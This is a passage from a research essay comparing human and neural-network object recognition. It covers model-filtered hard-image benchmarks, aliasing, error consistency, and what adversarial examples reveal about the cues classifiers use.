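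Two findings suggest that leakage isn't the main reason accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still got less than 2% of the remaining photographs right. At least for a network of that size, training on similar photographs didn't help, so leakage could raise the score only if it involved the test photographs themselves. Accuracy has also risen on ObjectNet, a set of pictures taken specially for testing, with unusual backgrounds and angles. ResNet-50 scored 36.18% on it in Taesiri and colleagues' test, and the Perception Encoder scored 88.2% in Bolya and colleagues' test. ObjectNet is also public, but its pictures did not come from photo-sharing sites.

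The filter also made the starting accuracy of about 2% artificially low, so a rise of 90 points exaggerates how much classifiers have improved on hard photographs in general. The improvement of a little over 50 points on ObjectNet, which was not filtered with a model, is probably a fairer measure.

### Do hard photographs disappear?

Running the filter again with a newer model produces a new hard set. NaturalBench was built by looking for pairs of photographs that models such as CLIP matched with the wrong captions. Taesiri and colleagues also used CLIP to search seven ImageNet-style collections, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, for images it got wrong in all 324 versions of the image. People then removed images with doubtful labels, leaving the 10,980 that make up ImageNet-Hard. Some of these are sketches, artworks or pictures with artificial fog or snow rather than naturally hard photographs.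 Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong.

CLIP scored 1.86% on ImageNet-Hard, while the much weaker ResNet-50 scored 14.74%. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 71.28% and ResNet-50 scored 0.09%. Each model did worst on the set that its own errors had helped to create. This is strong evidence that a very low score on a filtered set depends partly on the choice of filter.

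Again, models other than the one used for filtering also failed. A version of CLIP that takes larger pictures scored 2.02%, and all 68 OpenCLIP models tested scored below 16%. The best result in 2023 was 39.00%, from EfficientNet-L2, which takes pictures 800 pixels wide and is 88.40% accurate on ordinary ImageNet. About 61% of its errors were between unrelated classes, such as a llama labelled "plectrum", but that figure comes from a language model that classified the errors using only the class names, not the pictures.

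As models improve, filtering the same pool for their mistakes yields fewer good photographs. Given the 36 most useful versions of each picture, CLIP recognised 97.16% of ImageNet-A pictures in at least one version. Taesiri and colleagues examined the 0.39% of ImageNet's validation pictures that no ImageNet-trained network recognised in any version. Some showed an object in a rare form, or a shadow that looked like a staircase. Others were too dark or blurred, or showed several objects but had labels for only some of them. Guo found that 61% of the pictures missed by 66 classifiers had wrong labels. Unless people check it carefully, a set filtered with a very good model will contain many pictures that the model missed because of flaws in the image or its label.

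Researchers can avoid this by choosing photographs for what they show instead of for a model's mistakes, as Mayer and colleagues did in a 2025 study with medical images of rare anatomy. On average, the vision-language models they tested got most of the rare cases wrong, at a time when the best models had little room left to improve on ImageNet-A.

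## How do people do on the same kinds of test?

In the test with rare anatomy, researchers showed medical students and models the same images and measured the gap between them. Many of the failures described earlier were reported without such a comparison. Researchers often assume that people would pass, which is a much safer assumption for some tests than for others.

### Would a person notice a one-pixel shift?

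Azulay and Weiss write that the difference between the two pictures in each of their pairs is "imperceptible to a human" and that people can recognise the objects equally well in both. They base these claims on their own examination of the pairs.

A one-pixel shift may not be literally "imperceptible". The cones, the light-sensitive cells we use for fine detail, are about half an arcminute apart at the centre of the retina (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). This spacing follows from the measurements in *Human foveal cone photoreceptor topography and its dependence on eye length*. If a screen has pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide and the viewer sits half a metre away, a one-pixel shift moves the picture by about 1.7 arcminutes, or across three cones. Someone who saw the original and shifted pictures in quick alternation would probably notice a jump.

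It matters more whether people recognise the object equally well in both pictures. They almost certainly do for whole photographs, but the closest thing to a test used smaller pieces. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) cut square regions out of ImageNet photographs and looked for ones that a network classified correctly until they were shrunk by two pixels. They showed 40 such pairs to people, with separate groups of 20 for the two versions so that nobody could compare them. People chose among ten broad labels, such as "dog" and "boat". Their success rates for the two versions differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56 points.

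These numbers aren't directly comparable. The human figure is based on right and wrong answers. On that measure the network's drop would be 100 points, because the researchers chose pairs in which its answer went from right to wrong. The human figure may also be partly noise. Srivastava and colleagues don't say whether they ignored the direction of each difference when averaging. If they did, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 12 points between groups of this size, assuming that people recognise about 70% of the regions.

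### The eye blurs before it samples

The eye's optics partly explain why people cope with small shifts. Cones sample the image at separate points, so they can cause aliasing as stride does. Their spacing lets them represent up to about 65 cycles per degree, or 65 pairs of light and dark stripes across roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. But the optics blur the image before it reaches the cones. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* describes the finest detail the optics let through as reasonably well matched to the cones' spacing, which keeps aliasing low.

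Williams (1985), in *Aliasing in Human Foveal Vision*, tested what people see without this protection by using a laser interferometer to produce stripes on the retina that the eye's optics hardly blur. When the stripes were finer than about 60 to 70 cycles per degree, observers saw a pattern like zebra stripes, centred on the point they were looking at, instead of regular bars. Its properties matched those of a moiré pattern, the coarse pattern that appears when two fine ones overlap, in this case the stripes and the grid of cones. Williams (1988) recounts that Byram had noticed wavy, shimmering patterns in such stripes as early as 1944. Away from the centre of vision, people can see fine vertical stripes as horizontal.

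Human vision therefore also suffers from aliasing when fine detail reaches the cones. The eye's optics blur the image before the cones sample it, roughly as Zhang's blur does before a subsampling layer. However, this reduces aliasing only at the first sampling step. Camera lenses also blur the photographs that classifiers receive, yet much of the classifiers' aliasing arises in later layers, after nonlinear steps. The eye's optics can't explain why later stages of human vision don't have similar problems.

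Two other features of the eye may help. The cones don't form a perfectly regular grid, and Yellott (1982), in *Spectral analysis of spatial sampling by photoreceptors*, argued that this disorder prevents aliasing. The eyes also move constantly, even when we try to hold them still, so they sample the same scene in many alignments, while a classifier normally gets only one. In *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola*, researchers corrected the optical blur for 16 people and asked them which way a tiny letter E was facing. The participants could resolve details of 20.6 to 28.5 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute), finer than their cones could capture in a single fixed sample.

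### When people can see only part of an object

People do fail after small changes if they can see very little of an object. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues started with pictures of whole objects and cropped them or lowered their resolution in small steps. They stopped at "minimal images", which at least half of the participants recognised but fewer than half did after any further reduction. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that further reduction lowered the share of people who recognised the object by 71 percentage points on average. The drop was only 14 points for machine vision algorithms on the same crops, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked.

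The way they chose the crops could also have produced this difference. They picked crops at which human recognition collapses, and there was no reason for machines to collapse at the same point. Srivastava and colleagues did the reverse:

| Crops chosen because | Drop for people | Drop for machines |
|---|---|---|
| people fail after a small reduction | 71 points | 14 points |
| a network fails after a small reduction | 14.5 points | 56 points (confidence) |

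People and networks each lose the most accuracy on the crops chosen using their own failures. Similarly, CLIP and ResNet-50 each did worst on the photographs filtered using that model's own mistakes.

People are still less fragile than networks, because their recognition collapses only when they can see just a small part of the object, while networks also fail on large regions. Srivastava and colleagues tested every possible square region of several sizes in 500 ImageNet photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. For regions 80% as wide as the photograph's shorter side, shrinking the region by two pixels could change whether ResNet was right in almost 2% of cases. For regions 20% as wide as that side, the figure was almost 8%.

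A search of six of Ullman's original pictures found 13.4 crops per picture that made networks fail, compared with 5.3 for people, and the two sets hardly overlapped. The crops for people were centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while those for networks contained mostly background. The counts partly reflect the search methods, since a computer can test every position, which isn't possible with a panel of volunteers.

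Aliasing isn't the main reason the networks fail on small crops. Srivastava and colleagues gave a small CIFAR-10 network a pooling layer that covered the whole feature map, and removed the stride from its convolutions. When they moved 12-pixel pictures around a black background, the share of one-pixel shifts that changed the label fell from 75% with small pooling regions to 10%. But when they moved a 12-pixel crop window over a larger picture, one-pixel shifts still changed the label for about 65% of the cropped regions. The pixels that enter and leave at the edges of a tiny crop may be a large part of the evidence, and people depend on such evidence too.

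### Objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, report one of the highest failure rates in this literature. They placed 3D models of 30 familiar things, mostly vehicles, in random positions and orientations. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, labelled a median of 3.09% of the pictures correctly. It had scored 83.23% on ordinary views of the same models, so unrealistic rendering can't be the main reason for the failures.

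Alcorn and colleagues say people can recognise many of the misclassified pictures, but "many" could be a small share of the total. The objects varied in distance as well as angle, and the network did better when they were close. A person might also struggle with a distant bus seen from below, so the network's 97% failure rate doesn't measure a gap between networks and people.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 people on pictures of 51 objects, both upright and rotated in three dimensions, on a plain background. Participants saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering noise, and then chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50%. Afterwards they saw the same pictures again without a time limit.

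| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With unlimited time, people took two seconds on average, and rotation made no difference to their accuracy. When they saw the picture for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the vision networks. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain needs time to accumulate evidence or to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, and that the flickering noise interrupts this. The five vision networks can't use extra time, because they perform the same number of steps for every picture.

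The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues picked the poses using another network, EfficientNet, which had misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures. For those, the wrong label offered as a choice was EfficientNet's mistaken answer. The five vision networks averaged 54.2% on them and 80.0% on the other rotated pictures. EfficientNet misclassifies only 14.5% of random poses, so the five networks would have averaged roughly 76% on random poses. That is still far below people's score, but the gap is much smaller than one might expect from Alcorn's 97% failure rate.

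Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about one point of the accuracy of people who had unlimited time, so not every neural network fails on unusual poses. Gemini's accuracy was only 4.7 points lower on the pictures that EfficientNet had misclassified than on the others.

Ollikka and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes. All five vision networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it even after seeing it for 40 milliseconds. The networks also recognised jellyfish that people mistook for lampshades. The researchers think that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details, though they based this on a small number of examples.

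Newer models also have trouble with overall form. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on pictures that hide a word, animal or face, for example in a field of dots or within another scene. The models identified 18.68% of the hidden targets on average, and the best scored 29.69%. Seven people scored 66.43% on a sample of the pictures. The same models averaged 78.39% on ordinary photographs of animals, so their trouble was with the hidden form. However, the researchers had removed pictures whose target people couldn't recognise, which favours people. Models also got no credit for correctly describing the visible scene if they didn't mention the hidden target.

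### Naturally hard photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. They don't report how many students took part, how many pictures they saw or how long they had. The students had also memorised the classes and spent months choosing clear photographs for the collection, so they were unlikely to have included pictures they couldn't recognise. Given Guo's estimate of how many labels are wrong, 90% is also roughly the highest possible score. The estimate therefore mostly shows that the students agreed with their own selection.

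Li and colleagues ran a small but proper test of people on ImageNet-A-Plus, their cropped version of ImageNet-A. They trained four young adults on three ordinary ImageNet pictures from each of the 200 classes. To continue, a volunteer had to score at least 90% on another 200 ordinary pictures. Two failed and dropped out. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of the hard pictures. They were allowed to look back at the training pictures but rarely did.

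Both annotators scored far higher than EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, which got 49.57% on the full ImageNet-A-Plus. But they were the better-scoring half of a trained group, and an untrained person who had to remember 200 classes would probably do worse. Later models may well do better than the two annotators. The Perception Encoder scored 92.6% on the original ImageNet-A, higher than either annotator, although the pictures in that set are not cropped.

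Even on ordinary test sets, accuracy depends on which photographs people choose. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Networks were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet pictures. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder photographs, because accuracy on ImageNet returned almost to its original level when they used only the easiest candidates. Two of them labelled the new CIFAR-10 pictures. People can evidently recognise the new pictures, but the pictures were included only if people could recognise them, so this doesn't show how often people would get them wrong.

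The time people need to recognise a picture measures its difficulty without relying on any model's mistakes. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) flashed pictures on a screen and asked people to classify the object. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest flash people need to recognise it. The pictures came from ImageNet and ObjectNet, and the flashes lasted from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds (The Decoder, *How one simple metric could change computer vision forever*). A network's failure on a picture that people recognise in 17 milliseconds is better evidence of a difference in perception than a failure on one they have to study for ten seconds.

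### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

A person and a network can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If each labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, they may fail on the same ten or on ten different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) distinguishes these cases with a measure called error consistency, which compares how often the two are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance.

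Let c be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa,

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e).

In the example, both are 90% accurate however many errors they share, so e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If both fail on the same ten photographs, c and κ are both 1. If they share five of their ten errors, c is 0.90 and κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If they share none, c is 0.80 and κ is about −0.11.

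Two people also fall far short of a κ of 1. Li's two annotators were both right about 384 of the 600 pictures and both wrong about 47, so c is about 0.72. Their accuracies give an expected share of about 0.66, which makes κ about 0.18. They had the same training and nearly the same accuracy, but agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. Slips, guesses and differences in knowledge all lower κ, so a network's κ should be compared with the κ between people on the same pictures.

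Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of people and neural networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. Agreement in errors (κ) averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. For CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual cortex, κ was 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. CORnet-S has feedback connections, so adding feedback evidently isn't enough to produce human-like errors.

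Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. But we would most expect them to differ on images whose shape and texture conflict, since people tend to follow shape and these networks tend to follow texture. On silhouettes, which have no texture, more accurate networks made more human-like errors. A high κ wouldn't prove that a person and a network use the same strategy either, because different strategies can produce the same answers.

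Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, found more human-like errors in models built to generate pictures. To classify a photograph with Imagen, one of these models, they added noise to it and had Imagen reconstruct it once for each possible label, using the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", for example. The label that gave the closest reconstruction was the answer. They compared the models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and rotated or blurred photographs:

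| Model | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 80% | 0.26 |
| ViT-L, a smaller vision transformer | 73% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 0.21 |

ViT-L was much more accurate than ResNet-50, but its errors were no more human-like. Imagen was less accurate than ViT-22B, but its errors matched people's better.

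Imagen's 0.31 can't be compared directly with the 0.331 for pairs of people, because the human figure comes only from the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, while Imagen's is for all 17 sets. The choice of pictures makes a large difference, as ResNet-50 scored 0.068 on the conflicting pictures and 0.21 across the 17 sets. Jaini and colleagues report that a substantial gap between Imagen and people remained. Imagen was also considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures.

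Ollikka and colleagues measured error consistency for unusual poses, comparing the five vision networks with people who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds. The networks' errors matched each other's significantly better than they matched people's. The selection of pictures probably exaggerated this difference, because it mixed poses that EfficientNet got right with poses it got wrong, which makes similar networks succeed and fail on the same pictures.

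All these comparisons depend on people making mistakes. With unlimited time, Ollikka's participants made so few errors on rotated objects that there was almost nothing to compare. Researchers therefore shorten the viewing time or alter the pictures, and the errors they collect may differ from the ones people make in everyday life.

Li and colleagues' annotators had no such time limit, and their results suggest that some of the same photographs are hard for both people and networks. The networks did best on the pictures both annotators had recognised, worse on those only one had, and worst on those neither had.

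## Are failures nobody constructed better evidence than crafted attacks?

A network's mistake on a photograph that people also find hard is little reason to think that the network sees differently. A mistake on a picture that everyone recognises looks like a better reason. How good it is depends on what "sees differently" means, because the unlike-humans thesis can make three separate claims:

- Networks and people get different pictures wrong.
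- Networks use different cues from people, or process the same cues differently.
- Networks do nothing that deserves the name perception.

The claim about errors is the mildest and the best supported, since a network's errors usually match a person's less closely than another person's do. Most of the dispute is about cues. The claim about perception is the hardest to test. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, quotes a similar worry from Goodfellow and colleagues, that classifiers construct "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data".

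A failure supports one of these claims only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If networks with human cues would fail a test 90% of the time, and networks with alien cues 95% of the time, failing it is very weak evidence about which cues a network uses. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026) defends a related rule that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of exposing the claim as false. She applies the rule to the claim that networks see as people do, but it applies equally to the claim that they don't.

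### Ordinary pictures and a fair test

Failures that nobody constructed are attractive as evidence mainly because nobody went looking for the network's weak spot. An attacker usually uses the network's weights to calculate how to change each pixel. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that nobody has similar access to a brain. A crafted image is therefore an attack on the network alone, made with full knowledge of it, whereas an unedited photograph gives the network and people the same test.

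A natural photograph also has a correct label. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions an overturned school bus on a wintry road that a network labelled "snowplow", and an umbrella with a honeycomb pattern labelled "chainlink fence". The first photograph shows a bus regardless of how people or networks classify it. Buckner argues that crafted images usually have no such fact behind them. They are artificial and made only to cause people and networks to disagree, so there is little that could settle the disagreement. Elsayed and colleagues had to assume that their small changes did not alter the true class.

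Failures on hard photographs also transfer between networks, but so do many crafted attacks.

### Filtration is also a search

Hard photographs lose much of their appeal once a model has helped to pick them. Suppose a classifier gets one photograph in a thousand wrong, and someone runs it on 5,000 photographs whose outcomes are independent. The probability of finding at least one failure is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

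A classifier that fails ten times as often is practically certain to produce at least one failure. Finding a failure therefore hardly helps to distinguish a very good classifier from one ten times worse, let alone to establish how either recognises things. The number of failures would be more useful, since the better classifier should produce about five and the worse one about fifty.

The search behind ImageNet-A was much larger. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the 81,413 dragonfly photographs alone would contain about 81 failures, enough for the 80 dragonfly photographs in the finished collection. The real failure rate was surely higher, but a collection of the same size could have been built from the failures of a far better classifier.

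ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A also breaks Mayo's rule, because the filter guaranteed a score close to zero no matter how the network recognises things. Other networks' scores were not fixed in this way, and they rose as models improved.

Researchers could do the same to people by showing volunteers a huge number of photographs and keeping the ones that most of them got wrong. People would score close to zero on that collection, but that would be a poor reason to conclude that they don't perceive objects. Ullman and colleagues did something similar with cropped pictures, and the machines of the time lost far less accuracy than people on the final reduction.

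Hard photographs are better evidence when the network being tested had no part in choosing them and people take the same test. Li and colleagues' comparison of two trained annotators with EfficientNet-B7 comes close to this, and the annotators scored more than 25 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that the network is less able than the annotators, but it might still use the same cues as they do.

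### A sampling fault is not a way of seeing

One-pixel shifts escape the objection about searching, because the experimenter chooses the shift in advance and counts every photograph.

Failures under small shifts may come from how a network samples an image rather than from the cues it uses. The alias-free redesign of ConvNeXt changed its label far less often after one-pixel crop shifts, with little loss of accuracy. Nobody has shown that the redesigned network recognises dogs by different cues from the original. If both use the same cues, the original's failures came from aliasing, and a network with perfectly human cues would have them too if it sampled the same way. The failures would then be about as likely whether the claim about cues is true or false.

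Unfamiliar framing may also explain some failures on hard photographs, because a network trained mostly on large objects may fail on small ones whatever cues it uses. But it leaves most of EfficientNet-B7's errors on ImageNet-A unexplained, since isolating the object by hand removed only about a quarter of them.

Firestone generalizes such replies using a distinction linguists and psychologists draw between competence, what a creature knows, and performance, what it does. For example, infants drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them objects, they stared longer at those floating without support than at those resting on a surface. They apparently knew that things fall but had poor control of their hands.

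A difference can also remain under a fairer test. A chimpanzee may fail to learn spoken English just because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to say that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

For comparing networks with people, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Ollikka and colleagues took the second approach by showing people rotated objects for only 40 milliseconds, and people then did about as badly as the vision networks.

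The distinction is harder to apply to a network than to an infant. An infant's hands are separate from what the infant knows about gravity, whereas subsampling is part of the calculation that recognises the dog. Firestone acknowledges that the distinction's exact status is disputed. Blaming every failure on performance would also make it impossible to show that a network is unlike people. A reasonable limit is to call a failure superficial only if someone can remove it without changing what the network has learned about objects. Aliasing probably meets this condition, but mistaking a red fox for a flamingo in a picture cropped to the fox does not obviously do so.

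Claims about human performance need the same scrutiny. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", a bias in which researchers judge other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of their students' accuracy on ImageNet-A could reflect this bias.

### What crafted attacks can reveal

Crafted attacks have a different advantage because they are experiments. The attacker makes a small change to the picture, leaves nearly everything else alone, and checks whether the network's answer changes. If it does, the network was using whatever the attacker changed. The images can be unnatural and still serve this purpose. Williams's laser stripes were also unnatural, and they exposed the effect of the grid of cones in the human eye.

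Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used attacks to find out what networks learn from photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average

E[y · f(x)]

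is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every picture, within a set limit, to make y · f(x) as small as possible. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. They help to predict the class, but a tiny change can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so networks learn these along with the rest.

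To test this, they built training sets in which only the fragile features could help. For each picture in CIFAR-10, they chose a new class, made a tiny change that led an ordinary network to assign the picture to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet.

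| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same new class for every picture of an old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is more striking despite its lower scores. If every dog in training had the label "cat", a network that relied on the visible dog would call dogs cats in the test and get almost everything wrong. These networks scored far above chance, so they must have learned something from the tiny changes that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

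This is stronger evidence than any failure rate that networks use different cues from people. If networks could learn only from cues that people notice, training on these pictures should have produced a useless classifier. Because the test pictures were unaltered, the result applies to ordinary recognition as well as behaviour under attack. It does not measure how much of a normal network's accuracy depends on cues that people don't notice.

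The same idea explains why attacks transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile features, so a change that reverses them in one network tends to do so in another. As expected, attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

However, Ilyas and colleagues mention some crafted changes from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that don't use predictive features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Such an attack is evidence about little besides those weights. Some fragile features may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes small patterns that appear meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns that belong to robust features.

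### Signal, noise or artefact?

Buckner accepts that networks find predictive features that people overlook, but asks what those features are. Features are usually classed as signal or noise. Buckner adds a third category, artefacts, which come from the instrument and can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps show where the light was, although there was no flare in the scene. Human vision has artefacts too. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one German forest reliably gave Buckner a visual migraine, so the migraine predicted the forest perfectly although it was not a feature of the forest.

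A fragile feature might instead be real but invisible to people. Many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, and some birds may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. We can't tell from a network's accuracy whether a feature it uses is an artefact, like the flare, or real, like the contrasts in plumage. Buckner suggests looking for the same feature with many methods, and checking whether acting on it changes anything else about the object.

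Failures under one-pixel shifts fit the description of an artefact well. Buckner's examples of artefacts include the checkerboard patterns that some image-generating networks produce. Engineers traced these patterns to the stride of certain layers and then learned to reduce them. Researchers have found that stride also causes much of classifiers' sensitivity to shifts.

Neither possibility supports the claim that networks don't perceive. A bird that sees an extra colour still perceives the feather, and so does a person whose vision sometimes produces artefacts. A network could likewise use different cues from ours and still perceive, so evidence that it uses different cues isn't necessarily evidence that it doesn't perceive.

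### Crafted images shown to people

A reader commenting on Mayo's post called imperceptible noise that fools classifiers "a sufficient proof they do not work the same way as humans". The reader assumes that such noise doesn't affect people, an assumption several groups have tested.

Elsayed and colleagues crafted changes to pictures that fooled ten convolutional networks at once. They had given each network an extra first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre. The changes were noticeable, shifting pixel values by up to 40 out of 255. Then 38 people saw the pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

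The control was the same crafted change turned upside down, which added about as much noise but no longer matched the picture's contents. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the crafted change than with the flipped one. In another condition neither answer was right. For example, people might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the changes did more than degrade the picture.

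Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how AlexNet had labelled 48 of the abstract patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool it. When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random alternative, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants beat chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people can tell when an image looks like something without appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog. A classifier can't make that distinction because it has to choose a label.

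The 88% makes the agreement between people and AlexNet look stronger than it was, because it counts everyone who matched AlexNet on at least two of the 48 patterns, plus half of those who matched it once. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that blindfolded people would score about 45% on this measure. On average, participants matched AlexNet on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half the patterns or more.

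Dujmović and colleagues also tested people with more tempting alternatives. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People's agreement with the network was 49.8% with random alternatives but 28.5% with tempting ones, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers picked the tempting labels by hand, for only ten patterns, so the low figure depends on a selection, as the high one does. But the network had chosen "volcano" with over 99% confidence from 1,000 labels, including lighters and table lamps. People seem to have noticed a visible property, such as an orange curve, that ruled out some labels but fit several others.

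The two groups also disagree about how to interpret changes that people can't see. Zhou and Firestone argue that people's failure to see them may reflect the limits of the eye, not how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, which people easily see but disregard.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested much smaller changes without a time limit. Its first experiment, which used brief flashes, has the same numbers of participants as Elsayed's and apparently uses the same data. In the most informative experiment, people saw two copies of one picture, each altered to push networks towards a different wrong class. For example, they were asked which of two nearly identical omelettes looked more like a cat. People leaned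 towards the copy altered towards "cat", and when the question named the other class, they leaned towards the other copy. A change of two steps out of 255 in pixel values was enough for a reliable effect.

The effect was small. At two steps, people's choices agreed with the attack 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to craft it. The most likely explanation is that people respond to some of the same cues as networks but give them far less weight. Hundreds of people would be unlikely to lean the same way as the networks if the two shared none of these cues, and the gap would be hard to explain if both gave the cues equal weight. This supports a moderate version of the claim about cues and counts against an extreme one.

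### Are crafted and ordinary failures separate?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect pixel attacks to succeed against any classifier that sometimes misclassifies noisy images. Much of the debate assumes instead that crafted attacks and ordinary errors are different kinds of failure.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near that point, at a distance d. Random noise with standard deviation σ pushes the point in all directions at once, but only the part of the push towards the boundary can cause an error. That part also has standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that land beyond the boundary is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,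 and so

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If σ is 0.1 and the network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the boundary is only about 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far, but the network usually still classifies it correctly because most of that movement is in directions that make no difference. An attacker who moves only in the harmful direction needs to change each number by only about one step in 255. Ford and colleagues found the nearest errors of real networks at roughly the distances this formula predicts.

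If a recogniser got only one noisy picture in a million wrong and its boundary were flat, the formula would put its nearest error about 0.48 away, only twice as far as for the network that errs on one in a hundred. A recogniser could therefore be far more reliable in noise than today's networks and still be fooled by small crafted changes, so the existence of such changes is poor evidence that networks rely on cues unlike those humans use.

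For an unaltered picture, this argument depends on the boundary being roughly flat, and a person's boundary might curve away. For noisy pictures, a theorem gives a similar limit for any classifier. If a share μ of the noisy copies cause errors, at least half of the copies are within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

The connection doesn't extend to every ordinary failure. Training against attacks made Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network more accurate on noisy and blurred images, but reduced its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from about 85% to 55%. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, such training gave little or no protection against shifts and rotations. Ford's argument therefore links crafted pixel changes to noise, but not to one-pixel shifts or naturally hard photographs.

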